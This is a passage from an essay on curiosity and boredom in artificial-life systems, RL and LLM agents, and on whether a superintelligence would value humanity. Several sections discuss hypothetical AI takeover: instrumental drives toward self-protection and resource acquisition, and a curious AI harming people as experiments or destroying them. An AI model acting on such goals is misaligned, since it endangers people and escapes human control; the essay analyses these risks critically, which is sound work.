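In December 2024, Stanley and researchers at Sakana AI, MIT and other institutions presented ASAL, a system that applies the second of these abilities to artificial life. It runs a simulation, takes pictures at intervals, and gives them to a model trained on images with captions. The model converts each picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. ASAL then looks for rules under which each new picture differs as much as possible from all the earlier ones. It found grids of cells that, by this measure, keep producing new patterns, as the Game of Life does.

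ASAL can only reward novelty that is visible in an image and that its model has learned to detect. An image of Tierra's memory would probably not show that one program had become a parasite on another. ASAL could also reward a pattern that looks different at every step but follows a rule that a better learner would learn immediately.

AI agents can also serve as explorers. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. The training program chose the tasks from which AdA could learn most, and for a while AdA kept gaining abilities that surprised people. After about a month, the surprises became less frequent. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to both the limited richness of the tasks and the size of AdA's neural network. As in Geb, both the world and the mind set limits, even with 25 billion tasks.

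### The judges and the length of the runs

In most of these experiments, people or models trained on human data judged whether the world was interesting. A superintelligence might quickly tire of Geb, or it might find order that people can't see in a world that looks monotonous to them. Channon's gene counts don't depend on taste, but they also don't measure how much anyone could learn from the agents.

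One study that Packard and colleagues describe comes closer to measuring interest independently of human taste. Bedau and others ran a learning algorithm on a stream of patents and counted a new group of inventions as interesting when the algorithm could detect it as a statistically significant pattern. In principle, researchers could repeat this with increasingly capable learners and see whether the better ones stopped finding interesting new groups earlier or later. But because patents come from people, this would test human inventiveness rather than an artificial world.

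The runs are also tiny. If the estimate that 10^44 organisms have lived on Earth is right, a run of Geb with ten billion births would have about 10^34 times fewer. A simulated world that seems to have levelled off might still develop further after a rare event. For roughly the first two billion years of life on Earth, an observer would have seen little besides microbes and might reasonably have concluded that evolution had finished.

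*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* mentions another problem with using the Earth as a standard, which is that intelligent observers can arise only where evolution has gone on long enough to produce them. Even if evolution stalled early on nearly every planet, as it did in Tierra, anyone who wondered about it would be living on one of the exceptions. A traveller could therefore find life on many planets, most of it no more complex than pond scum.

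## Experiments with curious machines and with agents left without a task

Whether an agent keeps exploring depends on both how much its world contains and how its designers define novelty. Some early curious machines got stuck while they still had plenty left to explore.

### Surprise and the noisy TV

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents whose only reward was surprise. Each agent predicted what it would see next, and its reward was larger when its prediction was worse. The agents ran in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without access to the score or a signal that a game had ended.

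The agents often played well anyway. One version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and another discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the game restarted with a wall of bricks the agent could already predict whenever it ran out of lives, so it learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suspect that these games suit a curious agent because their designers lead players from one new thing to the next, which is help a traveller in space could not count on.

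A television that switches to a random channel at the press of a button defeats this kind of curiosity. The agent can't learn to predict the next channel, so its curiosity reward never runs out, as with the agent that throws a fair die forever. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agents an extra reward for reaching the last room. Without the television, curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. With the television, they learned far more slowly, although some still succeeded in long runs. A pattern that isn't random, such as the digits of π, can trap an agent in the same way if it is too complex for the agent to predict.

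OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes an early remedy called random network distillation. A neural network with fixed, random settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The same screen always produces the same list, so the second network's errors depend mainly on how familiar the screen is. The agent earns its reward from those errors. With this method, an agent beat the average human score in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* for the first time. One run found all 24 rooms of the first level.

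OpenAI called the method immune to the noisy TV. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still treats the problem as open, because existing methods need either strong assumptions or a lot of data to filter out noise. One likely reason is that static never shows the same picture twice, so it takes a long time to become familiar.

Their own agent is rewarded for learning progress, measured as the recent fall in its prediction error, so static gives it almost no reward. In a maze and in Atari games with added noise, this agent explored more or scored higher than the leading alternatives.

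### Asking a language model what is interesting

An agent that follows learning progress can still waste its time, because there are endless trivial things to learn. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. They addressed this by asking a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which tasks people would find interesting to learn next.

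In one test, the agent learned to play a simplified version of *Minecraft* with 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, such as collecting wood. They mixed these with 90 boring variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. GPT-3 picked out the boring tasks based on what the agent could already do, and the training program then made them a thousand times less likely to come up. Agents trained this way did better than agents that followed learning progress alone. But the boring tasks differed from the interesting ones only in a number, so GPT-3 only had to recognise one simple kind of repetition.

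Newer systems rely more on experimental results to determine what is interesting. AutoDiscovery has a language model estimate how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after testing it on real data, and searches more in directions where the estimate changes more. WorldLLM keeps a written list of hypotheses about its surroundings and seeks out events that they predict badly. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) regard both as progress towards real curiosity, although people still supply the data or the range of hypotheses.

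They argue that most language-model agents fall well short of it. Such an agent uses a language model to choose actions, reads the results as text, and continues from there. The model itself stays the same throughout, so the agent may try many things only because it picks its words partly at random. Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious only if it did the following:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
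2. It improves those predictions from what it observes.
3. It chooses actions because it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps the improvement after the text it was working from has gone.
5. For open-ended curiosity, it also decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent studying a new material might think up many hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent would first run the experiment that would best distinguish between them.

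One objection is that a language model's predictions already improve as it reads more of what has happened. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this might meet the first two conditions. But it gives the agent no reason to seek out informative results, and the improvement is lost when the text is removed. They also distinguish an agent that is not curious from one whose curiosity nobody has demonstrated. They recommend the second, more cautious description when researchers can't see how a system works and nobody has yet tested its behaviour.

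### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six language models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. Each cycle after the first started from the note the model had written at the end of the previous one. Each model could also save notes in a database and write to a human operator, who replied briefly but set no tasks.

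Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In systematic production, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In methodological self-inquiry, it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In recursive conceptualisation, it built philosophical theories about its own nature.

| Model | Systematic production | Methodological self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
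| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent drew on what it knew about ant colonies to propose a "negative pheromone" that would steer simulated ants away from bad routes, then wrote an algorithm for it. It couldn't run the code, but it found four bugs by working through it step by step. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by writing to the operator. It read its notes first, and treated the failed prediction as a finding. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness. It ended by concluding, just after the operator mentioned being mortal, that a finite conversation means more than an endless one, so even brief replies could change the direction of a run.

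No agent asked for more abilities, complained about its tools or its interrupted existence, or tried to keep running after its session ended. The agents also seldom repeated themselves. The software was set to warn an agent if its reflections became more than 70% similar from one cycle to the next, but it rarely gave that warning.

Ten cycles gives an agent little time to become repetitive. The instructions also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration, so they were less neutral than "do what you want" suggests. Szeider set the models to choose their words with little randomness, which may have made runs of the same model more alike, though Grok 4 still did something different each time.

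A much smaller model repeated itself a great deal. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent based on Qwen3-4B set its own tasks in a folder of files. It explored the folder only when its instructions encouraged it to, and then it often reread the same files. It chose standard programming exercises, such as a calculator, a leap-year checker and several programs to detect square numbers.

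Some of the repetition occurred because the agent kept its long-term memory in a file, and when it forgot to record a finished task, it often set itself the same task again. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record each task, what it did and the result. When a person asked for something more novel, it complied in the next run but didn't save the request, and soon lost it.

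### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a more capable model a simulated body and much more time. They left 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a small island for 30 hours each. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent read a text description of every object and could walk, jump, carry, place and throw. It had no reward, score or curriculum. Every hour the software restored the island and cleared the text the model was working from, but kept any files the agent had written.

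The agents climbed, stacked towers, drew pictures with the cubes, and bowled with the rock. They often returned to an activity in a new form. One drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its list of earlier figures to avoid repeating one. Another spent most of its last 15 hours laying out stars, crosses and constellations with the same few objects. Each pattern was new, but the agent may have had little left to learn from arranging twelve cubes. Some agents also paused, replying with only a full stop each time they were automatically prompted to continue.

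To find out whether the agents had learned anything, Cloos and colleagues gave them four tasks and compared them with 13 newcomers that used the same model but had empty memory files. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, as did two of the newcomers. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers.

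The researchers then edited the agents' files. Throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks barely changed. Notes could also hurt performance. One agent had wrongly recorded that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted that note.

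Several agents also discovered that an object thrown mid-jump keeps the speed of the jump and so flies much higher, which the island's designers had not known. One agent predicted that throwing while falling would have the opposite effect, tested this, and was right.

The agents' behavior is closer to curiosity, as Amayuelas and colleagues define it, than random sampling is. The agents predicted results, ran experiments and kept what they learned in files that outlasted the hourly reset. A stricter test would be to offer an agent two equally useful actions and see whether it preferred the more informative one.

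The set-up encouraged all this activity, however. In the 13 main runs, a file described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in learning. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without that file and with a shorter prompt, but the software was still designed to instruct an agent to continue whenever it stopped, so the agent could not end the run itself.

### Six agents on a budget

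In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents used several language models, and each agent kept a long-term memory, ran its own website and posted publicly. Every call to a model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead.

The agents started with a balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep itself running. From 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. In June a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami, the first income any of them had earned on its own. Another agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Unlike the agents on the island, these had a reason to stay busy whether or not they were learning.

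At first the agents did little except reply to messages. In late April the researchers removed an instruction that the agents had no independent goals, and also removed their habit of staying silent when idle. They also told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of unprompted messages then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues admit that they cannot separate spontaneous behaviour from the effects of the new description. They also kept adding tools during the experiment, and the agents could read about the project and discuss it.

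The agents were much worse at finding useful problems for themselves than at solving problems people gave them, though nothing in the study suggests this weakness is permanent.

### When models talk to each other

When two copies of a model talk only to each other, nothing new enters the conversation except what they write. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, the technical report published with the model, described such conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, with a shrinking vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

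Nobody knows exactly why it happens. One suggestion is that each copy answers its partner's warmth with slightly more warmth, so a small tendency grows over many turns. It also happens with models other than Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) took six models from six companies and had copies of each model exchange 60 messages. Several converged on the same state.

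Ko and Geiping studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of one model and some between different models. They converted each reply into a list of numbers, much as ASAL does with pictures. In debates between copies, these lists began close together but drifted into regions typical of each model. This also happened when the researchers replaced the opposing sides with neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

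They also calculated a separation score for each model:

score = average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies ÷ average squared distance of its own final replies from their centre

The models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. Ko and Geiping take scores above 1 as evidence that the regions are separate, but this formula can't give a score below 1, because the distance between two groups of replies already includes the spread within each group. Two models with identical sets of replies would score 2. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence than the scores.

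A model can also settle into a region without repeating the same words. For example, it can keep its usual style while it discusses 20 different topics. Ko and Geiping cite a clearer case of repetition from other researchers, in which a model that kept paraphrasing a text ended up alternating between two versions.

Agents can become more alike when they interact. In OpenLife, the agents developed increasingly distinct concerns in their own work but sounded much the same when they talked to each other. Their conversations revived agents that had gone quiet, but could also get stuck in loops.

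### Three explanations for repetition

An agent might repeat itself because its environment offers nothing else, because it can't remember or learn enough to move on, or because it has no drive to seek anything new. These experiments can only partly distinguish between these causes.

Similar agents explored the same maze successfully without the noisy TV, so a poor environment can't explain that result. In Nachkov and colleagues' study, the agent came up with more varied tasks from the same folder when it kept better notes, so the environment can't fully explain the repeated tasks. OpenLife's agents had few ways to earn money, but they had the internet, so a shortage of material probably didn't cause their loops. A poor environment could still explain the conversations between copies, because each copy had only its partner to respond to. Szeider's agents also had little to work with, but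 the models behaved differently from one another under the same conditions. The agents on the island may have made patterns late in the experiment because they had too little else to do. Cloos and colleagues could test this by giving the same agents a larger island with more kinds of objects.

None of the studies can rule out limited memory or learning as an explanation for the agents' behavior. Nachkov and colleagues saw the effect of poor notes directly, and editing the island agents' files showed that a single note can add or remove an ability. Twelve of the 13 island agents discovered and recorded how to climb a platform. The other never climbed one in 30 hours, so its narrow range of activities seems to come from something it failed to learn. The agent watching the noisy TV likewise never learns that the next channel is unpredictable.

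The third explanation fails for Burda and colleagues' agents, which had an explicit drive for surprise, though their designers had aimed it at the wrong thing. The question is still open for the language-model agents. Nachkov and colleagues' agent explored only when its instructions encouraged it, which suggests that it had little drive of its own. The instructions for Szeider's agents and for the 13 main island agents also encouraged exploration, so we can't tell from those runs what the models would have done otherwise. OpenLife changed its instructions partway through, along with much else, and the conversations did not test for a drive.

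### Why these agents say little about boredom or a superintelligence

None of these studies shows that a machine felt bored. The pauses on the island look a little like boredom, but one agent described its pause as a rest, and a prompt had described the agents as easily bored. Language models also learn to write about feelings from human text, whether or not they have feelings.

Asking the models what they experience doesn't help much. Szeider had each of the six models continue from each of the 18 histories and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). One history received ratings from 1 to 9, depending on which model continued it. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9.

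Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a questionnaire that includes a scale for rating the world as dull or worth exploring. As a group, the models rated the world as less worth exploring than 5,171 adults did on average, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human average. These answers may reflect how companies trained the models to talk more than what the models would do if they had a place to explore.

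These experiments are weak evidence of a trend that a superintelligence might continue. Cloos and colleagues had a language model rate how playfully three Claude models behaved, and Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the much less capable Haiku 4.5. But the ratings cover only those models, all from one company, and use human play as the standard. The models Szeider tested all came out within a few months of each other in 2025, yet GPT-5 always built things and Opus 4.1 always philosophised. That difference probably comes from training, so a superintelligence's behaviour would also depend on how its makers trained it.

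## Whether a superintelligence would need to be interested at all

If a superintelligence's behaviour depends on how its makers trained it, some superintelligences might have no love of learning. Harris expects a machine to get bored with the universe and Frey expects one to explore it insatiably, but both assume the machine would want to discover things. It could instead treat discovery as a chore to get through for the sake of another goal.

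### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, along which minds can vary independently. A superintelligence could therefore understand physics better than anyone and want only to count blades of grass. The exceptions include a very simple mind, which could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

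The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't predict which ones training will produce. Bostrom paired it with the claim that agents with very different final goals would do many of the same things to achieve them, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Knowledge helps with nearly every goal, so even a machine that only wanted to count blades of grass would probably do a lot of science.

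Some people think that curiosity is part of intelligence. In *Intelligence Reconsidered*, the writer Venkatesh Rao argues that the capacity to find thoughts interesting sets human intelligence apart from that of other playful animals, such as cats and monkeys. Elon Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Tesla probably shouldn't put too much intelligence into a car, because the car might get bored. But Rao also observes that many people who are very good at thinking don't enjoy it, so even humans can have the ability without the enjoyment.

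A more practical argument is that a mind without curiosity would miss important facts. Somebody who notices an odd patch of soil might dig there out of curiosity and find treasure she had no particular reason to expect. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers that a machine without curiosity could learn from such cases that odd things are sometimes worth checking. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises, and of digging up discoloured soil when that took little effort. In effect, it would estimate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do with an answer than without one, and compare that with the effort of finding out.

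Soares's essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure they value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of useful habits, such as paying attention to surprises. An effective AI needs the habits, but it wouldn't necessarily have the pleasure.

One reader replied that Soares leaves out how the AI becomes clever enough to plan its own investigations. A curiosity drive is an effective way to train a learner, as it was for Burda and colleagues' game-playing agents, so the finished AI may well have one. Another reader thought that learners develop curiosity only if their surroundings are unpredictable but learnable, and if they remember what they learn and live long enough to benefit from it. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit a grown cat's skills, but a robot cat could copy them.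 A large group of machines could explore even if none of them were curious, as long as each acted stubbornly on a different theory and all learned from the results.

The argument from training is hard to dismiss, because people acquired curiosity in a similar way. Evolution favoured useful exploration and produced creatures that enjoy exploring even when it is useless. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may pick up something like this. They still expect a superintelligence to end up relying on plain calculation instead, and they suggest that it might replace any curiosity drive it started with by something more efficient. But the same essay describes an AI that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to make itself want happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to keep that value.

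### When exploring stops paying

The paperclip maker in *In Praise of Boredom* ends up repeating the best method it knows. A choice between two levers shows why any agent that explores only as a means to another goal might do the same.

Suppose an agent wants only coins and has N pulls left. Lever A pays a coin half the time. Lever B is new and pays either 60% or 40% of the time, each equally likely. The agent tries B and keeps count.

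1. At first, the odds that B is better than A are even. Each coin multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each miss divides them by 1.5. When the misses outnumber the coins by k, the odds are (2/3)^k to 1.
2. The agent considers staying with B until the misses gain one more on the coins. If B is worse than A, this takes five pulls on average. Each pull costs it a tenth of a coin, so it loses about half a coin.
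3. If B is better, there is a one-in-three chance that the misses never gain that extra one. The agent would then stay with B and earn an extra tenth of a coin on every remaining pull, so its average gain is about N/30 coins.
4. Weighting the gain by the odds that B is better, the agent should continue as long as

(2/3)^k × N/30 > 1/2

With a trillion pulls left, this holds until k reaches 62. If B is worse, the agent gives up on it after about 310 pulls on average and pulls A from then on. If B is better, the chance of giving up on it by mistake is only about 1 in 80 billion, so the agent almost certainly keeps pulling B to the end. A thousand times as many pulls would raise the limit from 62 to 79, which adds only about 85 pulls of exploration. The amount of exploring a longer future justifies grows only logarithmically, like the number of record-breaking stars in a survey.

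*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes the same pattern on a much larger scale, with a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible recipe once. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, knowing but not caring that a person would find this boring.

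The conclusion depends on the improvements running out. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* argued that boredom is useful for any goal, because an efficient searcher avoids repeating searches it has already done. On this view, the paperclip maker stops exploring only because it has nothing left to find. In Zhu and Van Roy's insatiable bandit, an agent that wanted only its reward would have to keep testing new switches forever. Exploring would also remain worthwhile if the levers' payouts kept changing. But a physical process such as making paperclips has a maximum efficiency, so its improvements eventually become tiny. A superintelligence with such a goal would end up repeating itself, while one that wanted to prove as many deep theorems as possible might not.

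### Variety for its own sake

Yudkowsky thinks human boredom evolved because it made people explore, but that people now want new experiences even when exploring won't lead to anything better. A diner who has known her favourite dish for thirty years may order something else, expecting to like it slightly less, which the coin-seeking agent would never do. Yudkowsky counts boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. He suggests that aliens without boredom might all spend their lives playing the best level of the best video game anyone had found, while unconscious machines searched for a better one.

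He doesn't think people should tire of everything repetitive. They can't vary basic activities, such as breathing, and they have good reason to keep some general habits, such as changing their beliefs when the evidence changes. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it learns to watch its own code and sees itself carrying out the same steps each time. He wants novelty at the level between the very basic and the very general, where individual games differ.

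Some readers preferred a simpler rule, that repetition isn't boring as long as it serves another goal. Jumping in *Super Mario Brothers* is repetitive, but players don't mind because it helps them finish the level. The rule fits everyday experience well, but it also implies that the paperclip maker's work isn't boring, since every repetition serves its goal.

One objection was that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that these people still eat different meals and see different films, and look repetitive only from a distance. Another reader mentioned people who have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times. Others suggested that such players notice finer details each time, or that playing against friends keeps changing the game. That may be true, but as one reader complained, if watching the same film again also counts as novelty, the word is being used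 in a sense far from its ordinary one.

An agent might also vary what it does without valuing variety. One reader described boredom as a signal that the current activity neglects the agent's other goals. A superintelligence with 200 goals, each mattering less once partly satisfied, would keep switching between them. But it could do this forever by rotating through the same 200 activities, without learning anything from them.

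A mind that started without a taste for novelty would probably not give itself one. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* compares doing so to taking a pill that makes people delight in opening car doors. People already open car doors when they need to drive, and the pill might leave them opening and closing the door without getting in.

### Musk's case for a curious AI

In July 2023 Musk said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, quotes his reason: "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity".

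He made the same case to Patel in 2026, when he called Mars "kind of boring because it's got a bunch of rocks". He argued that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a few more robots or solar cells, much like the ones it already had, and would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. A mind trying to understand the universe should therefore want many types of intelligence as well as a large amount of it. Musk noted that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have given them protected areas instead. He doesn't expect humans to control a far greater intelligence, and he described his hopes as probabilities.

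Musk's argument is the comparison between the barren planets and the library, with humanity as the library. Few people would dispute that there is more to learn from the Earth than from Mars. But the argument also assumes that the AI would value learning for its own sake, and would decide that the best way to learn from people is to let them flourish.

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander attacks the last step. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies." A curious AI might keep half of humanity happy and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study only simulations that take few resources. Even if it did help people flourish, it would eventually learn what they do when flourishing and move on, as scientists did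 after building colonies of contented rats. Schmidhuber's formula leads to the same worry. An AI that cared about history might not need living people either. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the same supplement as *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, suggests that it could keep a digital record of how their atoms were arranged.

An AI might also be able to make something it finds more interesting than humanity. Alexander asks whether it would replace people with intelligent lizards if it found lizards more interesting. When Patel raised a similar objection, Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would be dull. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the AI could make its robots different from one another. He also points out that understanding the universe is not the same goal as watching interesting things happen.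 An AI that wanted to know where humanity was going would find this easiest to work out if humanity was going nowhere. If it redesigned people to be as interesting as possible, they might not enjoy the result.

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to specify curiosity. An AI rewarded for acting curious might discover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons, but what it really wants might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. The easiest way to achieve that could be to destroy the solar system. If it were curious only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children. If it measured interest by algorithmic information, it would prefer random noise to people. Burda and colleagues' agents similarly stayed to watch the noisy television.

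Alexander sympathises with Musk's aims, because an AI that permanently adopted the values of one time and place could end moral progress. But he would start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could then order it to be curious, and could still stop it if it began dissecting people.

### The best defence of Musk's view

The best case for Musk's view is that a superintelligence would give up very little by leaving people alone. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the Sun is only one of the stars within reach. A commenter on *varieties of doom*, an essay about ways AI could go wrong, observes that even full control of the Earth would be a very small concession.

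A curious superintelligence could learn much more by preserving the Earth than from one more barren planet, which would teach it almost nothing. The Earth might be the only inhabited planet it ever found. If it wanted to study intelligent lizards, it could make them from another planet and keep people too. Destroying humanity would be irreversible, so a mind that is unsure what it will want to know later has a reason to wait. And if human history is computationally irreducible, no simulation that used little computation could show what people would do next.

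These points answer fairly well the objection that the AI could make something better from the same matter, at least once it had plenty of matter elsewhere, because early on the Earth would be its nearest supply. The points do less to protect people's welfare, because an AI that kept humanity for study would have no reason to cure diseases and might learn more from experiments than from watching. The defence is also weak for an AI that values information only as a means, because it would stop needing people once it had learned whatever helped with its other goals.

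### Whether an indifferent AI would make anything interesting

People disagree about whether a superintelligence that killed everyone and pursued goals quite unlike human ones would still produce anything a human visitor would find interesting. "Why No *Interesting* Unaligned Singularity?" begins with Yudkowsky answering no when someone asks whether such an AI might at least do something amusing or cool. The post defends his answer by arguing that training settles on the first simple goal that works well enough. Evolution gave people a desire for sex rather than for spreading their genes, because no early animal could have understood what a gene was. A goal that nearly matched human values would be very complicated, so a search that favoured simple goals would almost never find it.

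One reader challenged this by suggesting that human values are less peculiar than they look and may come from common drives, including curiosity. Another denied that real training methods favour simplicity as the argument requires. A third asked why machine learning couldn't produce something interesting when evolution, an equally mindless process, had produced people. Others thought the standard for being interesting was low, and one said he would find warp drives and shells of machinery around stars cool even if he did not value them much.

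In support of the more hopeful view, *varieties of doom* estimates the chance that AI successors would have each of six traits, including consciousness, boredom and a drive to learn actively, and multiplies the results to get about 46%. It then lowers this to about a third to allow for traits not on the list. A commenter objected that multiplying is valid only if the traits are independent. If each trait had an 88% chance and they were independent, an AI would have all six about 46% of the time and none of them about three times in a million. If they always came together, perhaps because training on human writing produced them all, the chance of the best outcome, having all six, would rise to 88%, and the chance of the worst, having none, would rise to 12%.

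Another commenter pointed out that, on Yudkowsky's view, losing any one of these traits would destroy nearly all the value, so an AI with five of them would be little comfort. In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares picture a region of the galaxy where machinery surrounds every star and nobody is happy about it. They guess, with little confidence, that a superintelligence would have well below a 50% chance of caring about consciousness.

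Part of the dispute is about the word "interesting". Yudkowsky's critics often mean that people could admire or learn from what the AI built, while his defenders mean that it would contain something worth valuing. A superintelligence with almost any large goal would have to invent remarkable technology, which any surviving human engineers could study for a very long time. But it might not invent equally everywhere. In the cheesecake example, the AI does nearly all its research in one galaxy and uses the same recipe in the other 999,999,999.

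## Consequences for space settlement and for the value of large futures

The futurist John Smart expects advanced minds to leave other galaxies alone. In his 2012 article *The transcension hypothesis*, he proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation turns away from outer space and moves into ever smaller and denser computers, until it ends up in something like a black hole.

### Why advanced minds might turn inward

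Smart's main reason is that dense machines get more computing out of the same space, time, energy and matter. He thinks black holes may be ideal places to compute and learn. Clocks run slowly near a black hole, so a mind living there could reach the outside universe's distant future after what seemed a short wait. In a 2021 restatement, Smart also mentions speculation by a few astrophysicists that black-hole-like places could connect advanced civilisations almost instantly. Each civilisation's science and experience would be incomplete, so they could learn from one another. A mind that wanted to learn would probably gain far more from such a meeting than from another survey of barren planets, but nobody knows whether the meeting is physically possible.

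Smart also believes that the most complex networks in history have always grown inward, towards greater density. Computers fit the pattern, since a phone now outperforms machines that once filled a room. But people responded by making billions of phones. Denser technology makes each kilogram of matter more useful, which could be a reason to collect more matter.

Astronomers could test some of the hypothesis's predictions. Every civilisation's stray radio and television signals should stop as it turns inward. Planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the older civilisations would already have left. This second test would be hard to interpret, because exploding stars might also have killed off life closer to the centre. Smart also suggests that advanced civilisations might forbid one-way messages to younger ones, because a message would make its recipients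 more alike and leave them less to teach one another when they finally met.

Vinn (2026) argues in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* that an intellect that already had boundless memory, unlimited processing power and perfect communion with other minds would not need a technological civilisation. That seems true, but a mind made of matter would need a great deal of technology to approach that state.

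### Whether every civilisation would choose alike

Smart offers his hypothesis partly as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy old enough to have produced many. To solve it, the hypothesis has to hold for practically all of them. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes the writer David Brin's "principle of non-exclusiveness", that alien species will not all behave the same way. A single expanding civilisation with ships that travelled at nearly the speed of light could fill the galaxy in about 150,000 years. An earlier review on the same site, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022), questions whether aliens would share a motive, since they are likely to be at least as diverse as life on Earth.

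Smart answers that civilisations develop as embryos do. Identical twins differ in many small ways but pass through the same stages, and he thinks a civilisation that stayed in ordinary space would be a rare developmental failure. A reader of his 2021 essay objected that the culture people grow up in greatly affects how they turn out. Smart replied that culture adds variety on top of a predictable plan.

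A deeper problem with the comparison is that embryos follow a plan because natural selection shaped their genes over many generations. Civilisations on separate planets would share such a plan only if the universe itself had descended from earlier universes that reproduced, which Smart considers plausible. He admits that there is little science to prove or disprove his beliefs about where machine life is heading. Also, an embryo that fails to develop usually dies, whereas a civilisation that failed to turn inward could spread across the galaxy.

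The lack of visible aliens is weak evidence for any theory about their motives, because there may not be any aliens. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) imagines God tossing a coin and making ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The expected number is five billion, but seeing none would be unsurprising, because that had a 50% chance. Estimates of how often intelligent life arises are so uncertain that the real universe could also combine a high expected number of civilisations with a substantial chance of none.

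### Reasons to settle a dull universe

A civilisation that found other galaxies boring might still want their resources. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) builds on Bostrom's point that acquiring resources helps with nearly any goal. A civilisation that valued happiness could make more happy minds, and one that valued knowledge could build more computers. Expansion might also take relatively few resources. Armstrong and Sandberg had earlier calculated that those of one solar system would be enough to send self-replicating machines to practically every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe.

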